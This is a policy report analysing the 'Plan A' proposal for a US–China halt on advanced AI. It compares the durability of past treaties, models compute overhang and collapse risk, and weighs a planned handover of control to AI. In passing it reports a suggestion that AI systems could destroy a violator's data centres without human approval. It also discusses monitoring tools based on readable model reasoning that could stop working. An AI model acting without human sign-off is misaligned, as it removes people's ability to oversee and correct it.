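| Data for Progress, September | More than 1,300 likely voters | Pause advanced AI until there are safety rules, and ban superintelligence? | 68% in favour | Team Human |
| AI Policy Institute, June | 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory standards or a ban on more powerful systems? | 66%, 21% | AI Policy Institute |
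| AI Policy Institute, June | The same voters | A temporary ban or no rules? | 63%, 17% | AI Policy Institute |
| The Argument, May–June | 3,008 registered voters | Is AI likely to cause human extinction? | 27% say likely | Jain |

The September poll found strong support for a proposal that combined a ban on superintelligence with a pause, so it is unclear which part persuaded people. Respondents also didn't have to choose between a ban and safety standards. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that in another September poll, Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

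These results suggest another way a halt could lose support. Its opponents could offer safety standards, which many worried voters would prefer, and weaken those standards later, without having to persuade voters that AI was harmless. This would be easier if few people chose candidates based on AI policy. Politicians also don't yet have much reason to expect that backing a halt would win them votes. Although 67% of adults disapprove of how Trump has handled AI, Ortutay and Sanders report that few think either party would handle it better.

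### Plan A's political assumptions

Plan A depends on an American president and Chinese leaders who want a deal far more than they do now. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a scenario meant to test a policy can't assume the political change the policy needs. He argues that fear of a shared danger doesn't settle who keeps the lead or who inspects military sites. Plan A would let Chinese companies catch up, which might make the deal attractive in Beijing but unacceptable in Washington. Chinese leaders might understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI under their own control.

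The authors don't expect governments to adopt the plan. Friedman reports that their individual estimates of its chances ranged from 3% to 15%. Rodriguez and Cox's summary gives 5% to 20%, but that range covers Plan A "or something like it", so the two don't necessarily conflict. On Lawfare's podcast in August, the host said that after the attack on Hugging Face, Kokotajlo had raised his own estimate from 15% to 18% and lowered his estimate for an unrestrained race from 30% to 20%. That is encouraging for the plan's supporters, but a few quiet years might lower the odds if one incident can raise them.

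Friedman also cites the authors' estimate that the deal would have about a 48% chance of collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years. Spread evenly, that is a risk of about 6% a year, which would give a deal made in 2029 roughly even odds of reaching 2040 in good order. On this estimate, even if the parties set a date for the delay to end, they could not rely on the agreement lasting until then.

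Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario deliberately assumes the government follows the authors' recommendations, so that they can work out in detail what would happen next. This answers the charge that they made a bad forecast, and a plan with a 10% chance of adoption can still be worth writing. But it leaves open whether leaders who adopted the plan would keep supporting it, which matters more for the argument about decay. Kokotajlo does concede that it was a political mistake to have almost nothing important happen in the scenario before the deal with China. He now thinks serious regulation at home should come first, because it would be easier to achieve and would make a deal more likely.

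In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi replies "Not with that attitude" to the complaint that Plan A will never happen, and tells critics to find an alternative. Friedman's alternative would begin with narrow obligations, limited inspections and domestic laws that could survive a change of leader, and would treat Plan A as a distant possibility. The incident channel and the agreement on military decisions are closer to his approach than to Plan A, but so far neither limits what companies may build.

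## How long comparable agreements have lasted

Scott Alexander gives two precedents in *Introducing Plan A*. The START treaties held for decades, and the Iran nuclear deal held for barely two years. A deal made in 2029 would outlast the scenario's whole schedule if it held for thirty years, but would end before the expert-level AIs arrived if it held for two. A wider set of cases gives a better idea of how long such agreements usually last.

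| Agreement | In effect | How it ended, or present state | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington and London naval treaties (first signed 1922) | August 1923 to December 1936 | Japan gave two years' notice in December 1934 | Japan began building the largest battleships ever in 1937 |
| Nuclear test moratorium | November 1958 to September 1961 | The Soviet Union resumed testing | A burst of tests, then a partial ban in 1963 |
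| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | October 1972 to June 2002 | The US withdrew with six months' notice | Russia abandoned the START II treaty the next day |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | June 1988 to August 2019 | The US withdrew, accusing Russia of building a banned missile | Russia promised not to deploy such missiles first, but dropped the promise in 2025 |
| START I | December 1994 to December 2009 | Expired | New START replaced it 14 months later |
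| New START | February 2011 to February 2026 | Expired, three years after Russia suspended it | Russia offered to keep to the limits if the US did |
| Iran nuclear deal | January 2016 to May 2018 | The US left | Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Since March 1975 | In force | The Soviet Union cheated until it broke up in 1991, and Russia's president ordered the programme to stop in 1992 |
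| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Since March 1970 | In force, with no end date since 1995 | North Korea left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006 |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone | Since January 1989 | In force, with every UN member taking part | Countries ended nearly all production of the original chemicals |
| Commercial whaling moratorium | Since 1986 | In force | Norway and Iceland hunt under exemptions they claimed, and Japan left in 2019 |
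| Recombinant DNA pause | July 1974 to June 1976 | Safety rules replaced it in stages | The US began relaxing the rules by 1979 |
| US pause on funding gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous | October 2014 to December 2017 | Case-by-case review replaced it | A new order paused such funding again in May 2025 |

Seven of the eleven agreements between states have ended, but only two, the test moratorium and the Iran deal, ended with little or no warning. In the other five, either a party gave months or years of notice or the agreement's term ran out. The whaling moratorium is also a reason not to assume that pauses always decay. Its members meant to reassess it by 1990, and it is still in force.

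### The test moratorium

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958, as they began negotiating a permanent ban. None had signed an agreement or had inspectors on another's territory. Each said it would refrain from testing as long as the others did. That summer, experts from both blocs had concluded that about 180 monitoring stations could detect all but fairly small explosions. Within months, American scientists reported that underground tests would be harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had assumed, and the negotiators then spent years arguing about inspections.

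The commitment to stop nuclear testing weakened before it ended. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first. France, which had never joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet government had promised to refrain from testing only as long as the Western powers did, and it later cited the French tests to justify its own.

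At the end of August 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded a bomb on 1 September. It carried out more than fifty tests in about two months, including the most powerful nuclear explosion ever. A series of that size takes months to prepare, so Soviet engineers must have started while their diplomats were still negotiating. The United States responded with an underground test two weeks later but didn't begin a large atmospheric series until April 1962.

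On 5 August 1963, less than two years after the moratorium ended, the same three governments signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They still disagreed about inspections. The United States wanted seven a year on Soviet soil and the Soviet Union offered three at most, so the treaty left out underground tests, which needed inspections to verify. Both superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before.

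The moratorium is good evidence that an informal promise without verification can fail within three years, and that a rival can use the lull to prepare. But the three governments could recover from its failure and try again, because no single series of tests gave any of them a lead that the others could not make up.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It has been in force for more than fifty years and nearly every country has joined, so by the usual measure it is one of the most durable arms agreements. Yet it failed almost at once to restrain the Soviet Union, which had helped draft it. In 1973, before the convention came into force, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, an organisation that hid weapons research inside a civilian drug and vaccine industry. The wider programme came to employ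 tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases.

The convention does not provide for inspections. A party that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials voiced their suspicions publicly in 1980, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this believable. The first senior insider to describe the programme, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak, and ordered the offensive work to stop.

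About 13 years passed between the clearest sign of cheating and the admission. In Gan's model of an AI pause, a secret programme needs 12 months at the start of the pause to overtake a rival that has stopped, and less time later. If cheating in the 1970s had offered an advantage as decisive as many people expect from superintelligence, the convention would not have protected anyone.

The other parties stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention, perhaps because Soviet cheating did them little harm. President Nixon had given up American biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, partly because the United States had nuclear weapons and did not need biological ones. A secret Soviet stock of anthrax was frightening, but it didn't change who would win a war. Negotiators later spent six years on a system of inspections, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Anyone who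 estimates a hazard rate from when treaties ended would count the convention as half a century of success, despite the cheating.

### The ozone treaty

CFCs, chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans, damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They have since tightened the terms repeatedly. In 1990 they agreed that rich countries would stop producing the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved that date to 1996. Poorer countries had longer, and a fund paid for much of their switch to other chemicals.

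Leaving the Montreal Protocol is unattractive because members may not trade the controlled chemicals with non-members, so a country that left would lose suppliers and customers. Members can also vote by a two-thirds majority to speed up the schedule for cutting chemicals already covered, without asking every parliament to ratify the change. As a result, the agreement has kept up with changes in the science and the industry for more than 35 years.

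Countries report their own production each year, but scientists can check the total by measuring the air. In 2018, researchers reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government promised to act, and global emissions had fallen sharply by 2019. The breach went on for about six years before scientists exposed it, but the treaty withstood it because the extra gas delayed the ozone layer's recovery only slightly.

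The Montreal Protocol has lasted 37 years so far, which shows that an agreement to give up a technology can last at least that long, contrary to the slogan that no such agreement can. It is weaker evidence that an AI agreement would last, because its members gave up very little. Chemical companies could sell substitutes, and often profited from them. A substitute for superintelligence that gave governments most of what they wanted without the danger might make an AI agreement similarly easy to keep, and Plan A's monitored expert-level systems are partly meant to be such a substitute.

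### What the lasting agreements had in common

Of the agreements between states, all seven that ended had only a few parties, while the four open to every country are still in force. This is partly a matter of definition, since the INF Treaty ended when the United States left, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty stayed in force after North Korea left. For AI, losing one capable member might do as much damage as a complete collapse, so the survival of the large treaties is less reassuring than it looks.

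A small membership also leaves the parties exposed to outsiders. RFE/RL reported that in February 2026 the American official Thomas DiNanno told a disarmament conference that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate" when the United States faced several. The Americans had made a similar case for leaving the ABM Treaty, which stopped them from building defences against countries such as North Korea. Messmer (2026) writes in *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race* that some strategists came to see both the ABM and INF treaties as too restrictive. An American–Chinese deal on AI would face the same pressure from any third country that was catching up.

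Treaties with strict inspections have not always outlasted those without them. The INF Treaty had some of the most intrusive inspections in history and ended, while the Biological Weapons Convention has none and survives. Inspections have had a clearer effect on compliance. INF inspections stopped in 2001, as the treaty provided, and the banned Russian missile came later. But states also cheated on treaties that had some means of checking. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control and the Impact of the Russia-Ukraine War* lists the Soviet breach of the ABM Treaty among the signs that Moscow's record is problematic. The breach was a huge radar station in Siberia. American satellites spotted it in 1983, and the Soviet government admitted in 1989 that it was illegal.

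The cases differ most clearly in the military value of what they restricted. Ozone-damaging chemicals had some military uses, mainly in putting out fires, but no country's defence depended on them. Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave up weapons they had no firm plan to build. India, Pakistan and Israel wanted nuclear weapons badly enough that they never joined. Of the agreements in which major rivals limited weapons they considered central to their security, the longest lasted 31 years. An AI agreement would belong in this last group, because the United States and China both already treat AI as a military technology.

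### What larger samples show

Studies of other international agreements suggest that members rarely leave, though few of these agreements resemble a halt on AI. In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), the lawyer Laurence Helfer counted roughly 1,500 withdrawals from about 5,400 multilateral treaties since 1945. Many of those treaties have dozens of members and have run for decades, so the chance that a member will leave a particular treaty in any one year is small. Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas found a similar pattern in *Hello, Goodbye* (2019), which covers 493 international organisations and about 200 withdrawals since 1945. States were more likely to leave when their preferences had drifted from those of other members, or when others had already left. Nationalist governments were not the main cause of withdrawal.

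Countries can remain members of an organisation that has largely stopped working. Julia Gray's *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018) examined international economic organisations and classed about 52% as functioning, 38% as existing but making little or no progress towards their goals, and 10% as dead.

Alliances are closer to the AI case, because keeping a promise to an ally can draw a country into a war. *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (2000), by Brett Ashley Leeds, Andrew Long and Sara McLaughlin Mitchell, compared what alliance treaties from 1816 to 1944 promised with what governments did when war came, and found that governments kept their word about three-quarters of the time. This gives some support to a participant in the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, who says that countries sometimes honour commitments even when they would gain by cheating. But one broken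 promise in four is a high failure rate for an agreement on which everyone's survival might depend.

*Terminating Alliances* (2007), by Leeds and Burcu Savun, examines alliances between two states from 1816 to 1989. It finds that governments were more likely to end them early after a change in the threats they faced, their relative power or their political systems. Plan A's deal would coincide with very rapid economic growth and a Chinese catch-up in AI, so the plan itself includes at least one of these changes.

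In *Scraps of Paper?* (2003), Virginia Page Fortna analysed 48 ceasefires in wars between states after the Second World War. Peace lasted longer where the two sides had agreed on measures such as demilitarised zones, peacekeepers and joint commissions to settle disputes, even after she allowed for how likely the fighting was to resume anyway. The risk of a new war also fell as the peace continued.

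### Whether the risk falls with age

If the same were true of AI agreements, a planned end date might arrive just as the danger of collapse was passing. The eleven agreements between states in the table allow a rough check. They ran for about 297 years in total, counting each from the day it took effect until it ended, or until the end of 2026 if it had not ended. Seven of them ended, which gives a hazard of about 2.4% a year.

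| Age of agreement | All eleven | The seven with few parties |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | 4.0% a year | 6.6% a year |
| 5 to 20 years | 2.5% a year | 5.1% a year |
| Over 20 years | 1.6% a year | 9.6% a year |
| All ages | 2.4% a year | 6.4% a year |

The risk seems to fall steadily with age in the full set, but not among the seven agreements with few parties. The fall may therefore only mean that the fragile agreements ended first and the sturdy ones remained. The same doubt applies to cartels, many of which also fail early. Each figure rests on only two or three endings, so one more or one fewer would change it a great deal. The second column also contains no agreement that survived, which raises all its rates.

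These agreements did not fail independently either. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* notes that progress between Washington and Moscow often depended on their wider relationship, which has deteriorated sharply in recent years. Counting the endings of the INF Treaty and New START as two separate failures therefore partly double-counts the same cause.

An AI agreement could follow either pattern. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review of the scenario, suggests that the deal could become more stable as AI gets better at enforcing it. In the scenario, lie detectors work on people by the late 2030s, and a leader who refused a test would need an excuse. The reviewer gives lie detection about a 70% chance of becoming reliable in time, but points out that enforcement would be weakest when the deal began. Meanwhile, algorithmic progress and growing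 stocks of chips would make cheating easier each year. The outcome depends on whether verification improves faster than the methods of evading it. Past treaties offer little guidance on this, because missiles did not become a hundred times cheaper while the treaties were in force.

### The estimate for Plan A's deal

Friedman does not explain how Plan A arrives at its 48% chance that the deal collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, a participant refers readers to a supplement on the deal's decline for "my probabilistic estimates", which suggests one person's judgement rather than a rate calculated from past treaties. The figure is still a useful starting point because it comes from people who want the deal to succeed.

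If the hazard rate is constant at h, the chance that the deal is still in good order after t years is

S(t) = e^(−ht).

A 48% chance of failure within ten years means S(10) = 0.52, so the failure rate h is −ln(0.52)/10, or about 6.5% a year. The chance of failure within any one year is slightly lower, 6.3%, because the rate applies continuously. The half-life is ln(2)/h, or 10.6 years. The deal would have a 72% chance of lasting five years, 27% of lasting twenty and 14% of lasting thirty.

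This rate is almost the same as the 6.4% for the seven past agreements with few parties. The match is partly a coincidence, since leaving out the two agreements that expired would lower the historical rate to 4.6%. But it makes 48% look like a reasonable guess rather than an unusually pessimistic one.

Assuming a constant hazard makes little difference over ten years but a large one over thirty. The next table keeps the ten-year figure at 52% and varies only how the risk changes with the deal's age. In the first row, the risk falls in inverse proportion to the square root of age, so a four-year-old deal faces half the risk of a one-year-old deal. In the last row, the risk rises in proportion to age.

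| Yearly risk | Lasts 1 year | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls with age | 81% | 63% | 52% | 40% | 32% |
| Stays constant | 94% | 72% | 52% | 27% | 14% |
| Rises with age | 99% | 85% | 52% | 7% | under 1% |

Suppose the deal has lasted ten years and the parties must decide whether to continue it for another ten. The chance that it would last is 76% if the risk of collapse falls with age, 52% if the risk is constant and 14% if it rises. The paper's estimate fits all three cases equally well, but a leader could reasonably wait in the first and would have good reason to hurry in the last.

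The 48% estimate also combines serious impairment with outright collapse. A deal can be seriously impaired, for instance because inspectors have lost access to some sites, while both sides still hold back. The chance of outright collapse must therefore be lower than 48%, though Friedman doesn't report how much lower. The estimate is also for Plan A, whereas the people who want to avoid a planned date mostly favour a longer halt. *AI 2040* says that such a halt, even if governments implemented it well, "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so".

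### Expiry, renewal and collapse

New START shows how hard it can be to say when an agreement ended. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but promised to respect the limits, as The Republic reports. The American government concluded that Russia may have gone slightly over the limit on deployed warheads for parts of 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. When the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, it had been a "hollow shell" for three years, according to the Atlantic Council (2026).

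New START lasted nine, twelve or fifteen years, depending on which event one counts as its end. Even fifteen years may understate how long the two sides held back. Fox News reported that a week after the treaty expired, Russia was still saying it would keep to the limits as long as the United States did. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* mentions reports that the two governments had agreed to work on a successor, though it predicts that both will deploy more weapons anyway. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the two sides also lost the exchange of information and a regular channel for talks, and without these each is more likely to plan for the worst.

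An expiry date also gives people time to prepare. The 2020 essay *The End of Arms Control?* already anticipated that New START would run out without a replacement. Governments often choose expiry dates deliberately. Barbara Koremenos found in *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005) that they are more likely to limit an agreement's duration when they are unsure how its benefits will be shared, so that they can renegotiate once they know more. Expiries that result from this caution shouldn't be counted as failures.

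Some agreements have lasted well beyond their original end dates. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and its members made it permanent when that term ended in 1995. The START treaties are Plan A's main example of decay, but they also include one of the clearest cases of renewal. START I expired in 2009 with no successor ready. The two governments said they would continue in its spirit, and its replacement came into force 14 months later.

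### What past treaties cannot show about AI

The table includes only agreements that governments managed to reach. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that rivals usually fail to reach one, because inspections thorough enough to reveal cheating would also reveal secrets that an enemy could use in a war. The table therefore covers the easier cases. If fear of superintelligence pushed the United States and China into a deal they would normally have found impossible to verify, it might be more fragile than any agreement in the table. But the same fear would give them a stronger reason to keep it than countries have had to keep most arms treaties.

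None of these agreements restrained a race that the parties expected to give the winner a decisive advantage. Japan built bigger battleships after leaving the naval treaties, but other navies could build them too. The Soviet Union stockpiled deadly germs, but its rivals still had nuclear weapons. If AI offered such an advantage, the hazard for an AI agreement would rise above 6.5%, perhaps far above, in the years when either side thought it could win.

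The closest historical parallel may be the American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would own or control dangerous nuclear work everywhere. The Soviet Union rejected it, and the two countries didn't sign their first treaty limiting nuclear tests until 1963. *Plan A by AI 2040* considers that the Baruch Plan was not hopelessly far from succeeding, and that the United States and China are further from a cold war today than the superpowers were then. But because the Baruch Plan never took effect, it can't show how long such an agreement would have lasted.

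## What happens when an agreement collapses

The Soviet Union broke the nuclear test moratorium in 1961, and less than two years later it signed a partial test ban. If governments could replace a broken AI agreement as easily, they would have little reason to deliberately end one early. The argument for a planned end holds only if a collapse would be clearly worse, and that depends mainly on what the parties have built up by the time the agreement breaks.

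### How much compute builds up

Chip production can continue during a pause on training. Over a five-year pause, installed compute grows about 1,000-fold (2^10) if it doubles every six months, and 32-fold if it doubles every year. Matthew Barnett warned about this build-up, called a compute overhang. If the parties also freeze chip production, installed compute barely grows.

People who want a slowdown also worry about what happens when an agreement collapses. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) warns that an international agreement can keep a lot of compute from being used to improve AI, and that this could lead to "a very fast takeoff once the agreement dissolves".

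Better algorithms would multiply the effect. At the 3x rate, five years of algorithmic progress would multiply effective compute by 243. Combined with 1,000 times the chips, that is equivalent to about 250,000 times the original compute. If the number of chips doubles each year and algorithmic progress runs at half the rate, the figure is about 500. With the same slower algorithmic progress and no new chips, it is about 16.

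Chips and algorithms together have recently added about a factor of ten a year, according to *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), so a factor of 250,000 is a little over five years of normal progress. The danger of an overhang is that developers make up those five years in far less time, not that AI goes further than it would have without the pause.

How much less can be estimated from the equations of Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. They cover the same 18-month climb as his model of two countries, from AI that automates engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts, but with a single laboratory. Research speed again rises with the square root of compute, and also as the models doing the research improve. Gan himself considers a one-year pause, but his equations give these results for a pause of five years at the start:

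| Compute during the pause | Compute at the end | Research speed at the restart | Time to finish the climb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every six months | 1,024 times | 32 times | About 1 month |
| Doubles every year | 32 times | 5.7 times | About 5 months |
| Frozen | Unchanged | Unchanged | 18 months |

The table leaves out any better algorithms found during the pause and assumes compute doubles every six months after the restart. If chip factories had closed and compute stayed flat, the figure in the last row would be about 32 months.

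Plan A would create a larger overhang than any of these. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026), from the research group Forethought, calculates that compute in the scenario grows about 100-fold from 2030 to 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. It cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that an intelligence explosion, in which AI that does AI research produces ever faster progress, would be about five times as fast with ten times the compute. If the deal broke down in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks. In 2040 it would take a day or less.

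With Gan's square root, the same collapses would shorten a year to about five weeks in one case and about four days in the other. Nobody has observed how research speed responds to a ten-thousandfold change in compute, and some experiments take time however many chips are available, so I trust the direction of these estimates far more than the number of days.

Freezing chips would not guarantee a slow restart either. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* holds compute constant and starts from AI that can do all the work of AI researchers. It gives about a 60% chance that better software alone would then bring more than three years of normal progress in under a year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years' worth. The paper cautions that the exact numbers are unreliable, since they rest partly on guesses about how far software can improve. Still, they suggest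 that an agreement's start date matters. If a halt that started today collapsed, developers would still have to build AI that could automate their research before such a speedup could begin, whereas Plan A pauses software when they have almost built it.

### A race with more runners

Some of the methods that companies invent under Plan A would be too dangerous to use, and an international consortium would decide which. But companies would have to publish all their methods, so a government that left the deal could start using every forbidden one at once. Forethought treats this as another overhang, in addition to the one from chips.

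More countries would also be able to race. According to Forethought, the United States has 80% of the world's compute and China has 8% when Plan A's deal begins. By 2040, the United States has 35%, China has 20% and other countries have 45%. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads in capability by about four to eight months today, and says that much of China's progress comes from copying American work. Open research would remove most of that lead.

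Even if one side kept a lead, it would have trouble using that lead for safety. Suppose the leader is six months ahead at today's pace. If everyone moves 25 times faster, that lead shrinks to about a week. Spending a week testing a new model before using it for research would use up the whole lead, and a problem that took a month to fix would put the leader far behind. Because the last agreement had just failed, the leader would also be unlikely to accept a rival's promise to wait.

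How much worse a collapse makes things depends on how bad the original race would have been. Forethought points out that if an unrestrained race was already 99% likely to kill everyone, a much faster one can't be much worse. But if shortages of compute would have prevented an explosion, and the risk was only 10%, the overhang could create the danger the deal was meant to avoid. People who are moderately worried about AI therefore have more reason to fear a collapse than people who are nearly certain of disaster.

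### Whether anyone would destroy the chips

Plan A's remedy is mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and the chips would stop working without regular coded messages from China. China would put its own data centres in Canada on the same terms. If either government broke the deal, the other would destroy the violator's data centres. Each country would keep a reserve of chips in storage, about as many as it had before the deal.

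Forethought doubts that a government would respond to cheating by destroying the other side's data centres. If China caught the United States cheating, it could destroy the American data centres and lose its own in return, or leave them intact and join the race. Destroying them would not bring China level, because the Americans could copy out their models before the attack and would have about ten times as many chips in reserve, compared with about twice as many if the data centres survived. China would also have to destroy the American chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, and lose its own, which by then would mean most of both countries' physical economies.

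Fear of retaliation, which prevents attacks in nuclear deterrence, would here prevent the attack that is supposed to enforce the deal. Forethought suggests that reliable AI systems could carry out the attack without waiting for human approval. That might make the threat believable, but it would hand some control to AI years before the planned handoff.

The parties could avoid the problem by limiting chips from the start and letting software improve slowly. Forethought leans towards this, because adding chips later is easier than persuading anyone to destroy them. But it concedes that large models which reason in readable text are probably safer than small, efficient ones that don't, and that software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does.

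### What a planned restart could do with the same chips

There would be just as many chips in 2040 if AI development restarted on schedule as if the agreement collapsed. A planned ending is safer only if the parties can still control how they use those chips, and Gan's model shows how much safer that control could make it.

At full speed, his laboratory spends half its compute on making AI more capable, 5% on safety research and the rest on serving customers. If it waits a year while its compute quadruples, an eighth of the new total equals half of the old one:

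1/8 × 4K = 1/2 × K,

where K is the compute it would have had at the same stage without the wait. The laboratory can therefore follow its original path exactly, one year late, with an eighth of its compute, and use the other seven-eighths to make the models safer.

If the laboratory spends the year of waiting entirely on safety research, then puts all its spare compute into safety during the climb, the chance of catastrophe could fall from 75% to 2%. If safety research is only 69% as productive as Gan assumes, it would fall to 8%. Gan's inputs are again the AI Futures Project's judgements. The laboratory's customers would get nothing for 30 months, which few companies would accept without a law.

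After a collapse, a laboratory that used an eighth of its compute to advance would lose to one that used half. So the growth in compute that makes a controlled restart safer also makes an uncontrolled one faster. I think this is the best support for the claim that a planned ending is better.

But it also shows how hard control would be. After five years of doubling every six months, the laboratory could repeat its original path with about 0.05% of its compute, and so could a secret project that obtained that many chips. The parties to a planned restart would have to account for nearly all the remaining chips.

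### When a faster restart lowers the risk

Gan also considers a pause during which nobody learns anything. In his scenario such a pause can still help, though one might expect it only to postpone the danger or make it worse.

He divides the danger into two parts. One comes from running a model of a given capability, and grows with every month it runs. The other comes from each advance to a more capable model, and depends on how far capability rises. A pause lengthens the time people live with the current model. But if compute keeps growing during the pause, the laboratory afterwards moves faster through the later, more dangerous levels.

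If the laboratory stops for a year at the beginning, learns nothing, and resumes with its usual half of a much larger stock of compute, it finishes the climb in about 11 months instead of 18. Gan measures risk by adding up the hazard of catastrophe over time, and the total at full speed is 1.386. The year of waiting adds only 0.028, because the first model is not very dangerous, and the faster climb subtracts 0.201. The chance of catastrophe therefore falls from 75% to about 70%.

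If the pause begins later, the laboratory has a more dangerous model during the wait, while the risk that the pause removes stays about the same. A pause therefore lowers the total risk if it begins before month 12.8 and raises it if it begins after. This cutoff depends on the length of the climb, and moves to month 30 if the climb takes 36 months at full speed.

This result depends mainly on the assumption that the risk of each gain in capability does not depend on how fast the laboratory makes it. People who worry about overhang think faster gains are riskier, because they expect a hurried laboratory to miss warning signs that a slower one would catch. Gan acknowledges that catching up could add risk if they are right.

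A small increase in risk would reverse the result. Half of the danger at full speed comes from the capability gains themselves, and after the year's pause the laboratory makes the most dangerous gains roughly 40% faster. If that speed made those gains 25% riskier, the pause would have no benefit.

The assumption becomes hard to believe for longer pauses. For a five-year pause with compute doubling every six months, Gan's equations give a chance of catastrophe of about 59%, down from 75%, even though nobody has learned anything and the whole climb from automating programmers to surpassing every expert takes a month. That does not sound safer than a climb lasting a year and a half. The model also includes only one laboratory, which obeys the rules, and leaves out any danger after the climb is complete. After an agreement collapses, several laboratories would be racing, and they would probably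 keep going after the climb.

Gan's result is still useful against the simplest version of the overhang argument, that any pause followed by rapid progress is worse than no pause. Whether such a pause is worse depends on how much danger comes from haste, which nobody has measured.

### What happened after other pauses

If overhang is common, there should be examples in other technologies. In a forum post, one researcher describes searching for them in several hundred graphs of technological progress, which came from a database of 135 technologies and 21 detailed case studies. An example had to show steady progress, then a stop caused by something outside the technology, then unusually fast progress back towards the old trend as developers took advantage of better inputs.

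The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and did not properly resume until 1963. By then engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft. Once drivers put them in cars, the record rose rapidly for two years, then stalled again just short of the old trend.

The researcher found no convincing historical example of an overhang like the one people fear for AI. Progress in optical cables looked like an overhang on a graph, but it had stopped for technical reasons. American Prohibition seemed a good test because the government banned alcohol and then lifted the ban, while industry in general became more efficient. The researcher found no usable figures on the cost of making alcohol, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it.

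The researcher suggests several reasons. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. Investors and talented people leave a banned field, and the people are slow to return. AI developers are also among the biggest buyers of the chips they depend on, so halting AI would probably slow chip progress, whereas racing cars had no effect on the market for jet engines.

This evidence should lower confidence that a halt on AI would end in a burst. It applies less to Plan A, where governments keep buying chips and AI systems can do the research that missing researchers would have done. It also comes mostly from commercial technologies, which nobody was racing to develop for their own survival.

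Arms agreements are a closer comparison. Some were followed by bursts of this kind, such as the Soviet nuclear tests of 1961 and Japan's giant battleships, but the United States and Russia did not rush to deploy more warheads in the first days after New START expired. A burst seems most likely when only one side has planned the ending.

### What survives a collapse

People would keep what they had learned during a pause even if the agreement collapsed. In Gan's scenario, a month of safety research at the usual level reduces all later danger by 8.3%. If the laboratory pauses for a year at the start, moves its capability researchers' compute to safety and then continues at its original pace, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 15%. If half of what it learned stops being useful as models become more capable, the chance still falls to about 31%.

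A disorderly race might waste more than half of the safety research done under the agreement. Under Plan A, researchers would spend years studying models that reason in readable text. If competing developers then adopted forbidden methods that made the reasoning unreadable, some of the best tools for checking models would stop working just when people needed them most. Knowledge that applies to many kinds of AI is the most likely to remain useful, so the parties would have reason to fund this research even while safer designs were available.

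Institutions could survive too. Inspectors would still know how to count chips and examine data centres, and officials would know which rules had worked. The AI Futures Project similarly thinks that limits within one country would set a precedent and give governments experience they could use in a later international deal. The public would also have had years to see what advanced AI could do, and might press for a new agreement sooner than it had for the first.

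An agreement that eventually collapses can still have been worth signing, because the extra years have value of their own. If a race in 2031 would have killed everyone, and an agreement delayed it until 2036, people would have had five more years of life even if the later race ended just as badly. Some people would have died in those years of diseases that better AI might have cured, which reduces the gain.

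Whether the parties could make a new agreement depends on how much time they had before AI surpassed top experts. The United States and Russia took 14 months to replace START I, and they had begun negotiating before it expired. By Gan's equations, if the halt had frozen chip production, they would have at least 18 months after it collapsed, and more if it had begun before AI could automate programming. Governments frightened by the collapse might manage a second treaty in that time. If compute had instead doubled every six months during a five-year halt, they would have about one month.

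## Whether the risk of collapse sets a date for handing over control

If a collapse could leave governments only a month to prevent a much faster race, they have a reason to end the agreement themselves before it collapses. But keeping it for another year would allow more research, which may make the AI that takes control safer. Simple algebra is enough to weigh that possible gain in safety against the risk of collapse.

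### What another year of waiting is worth

The rule below is a simplification worked out for this report, though published models of when to launch superintelligence have a similar form. It needs four quantities:

- V(t) is the chance of a good outcome if the parties hand over control as planned, t years into the agreement.
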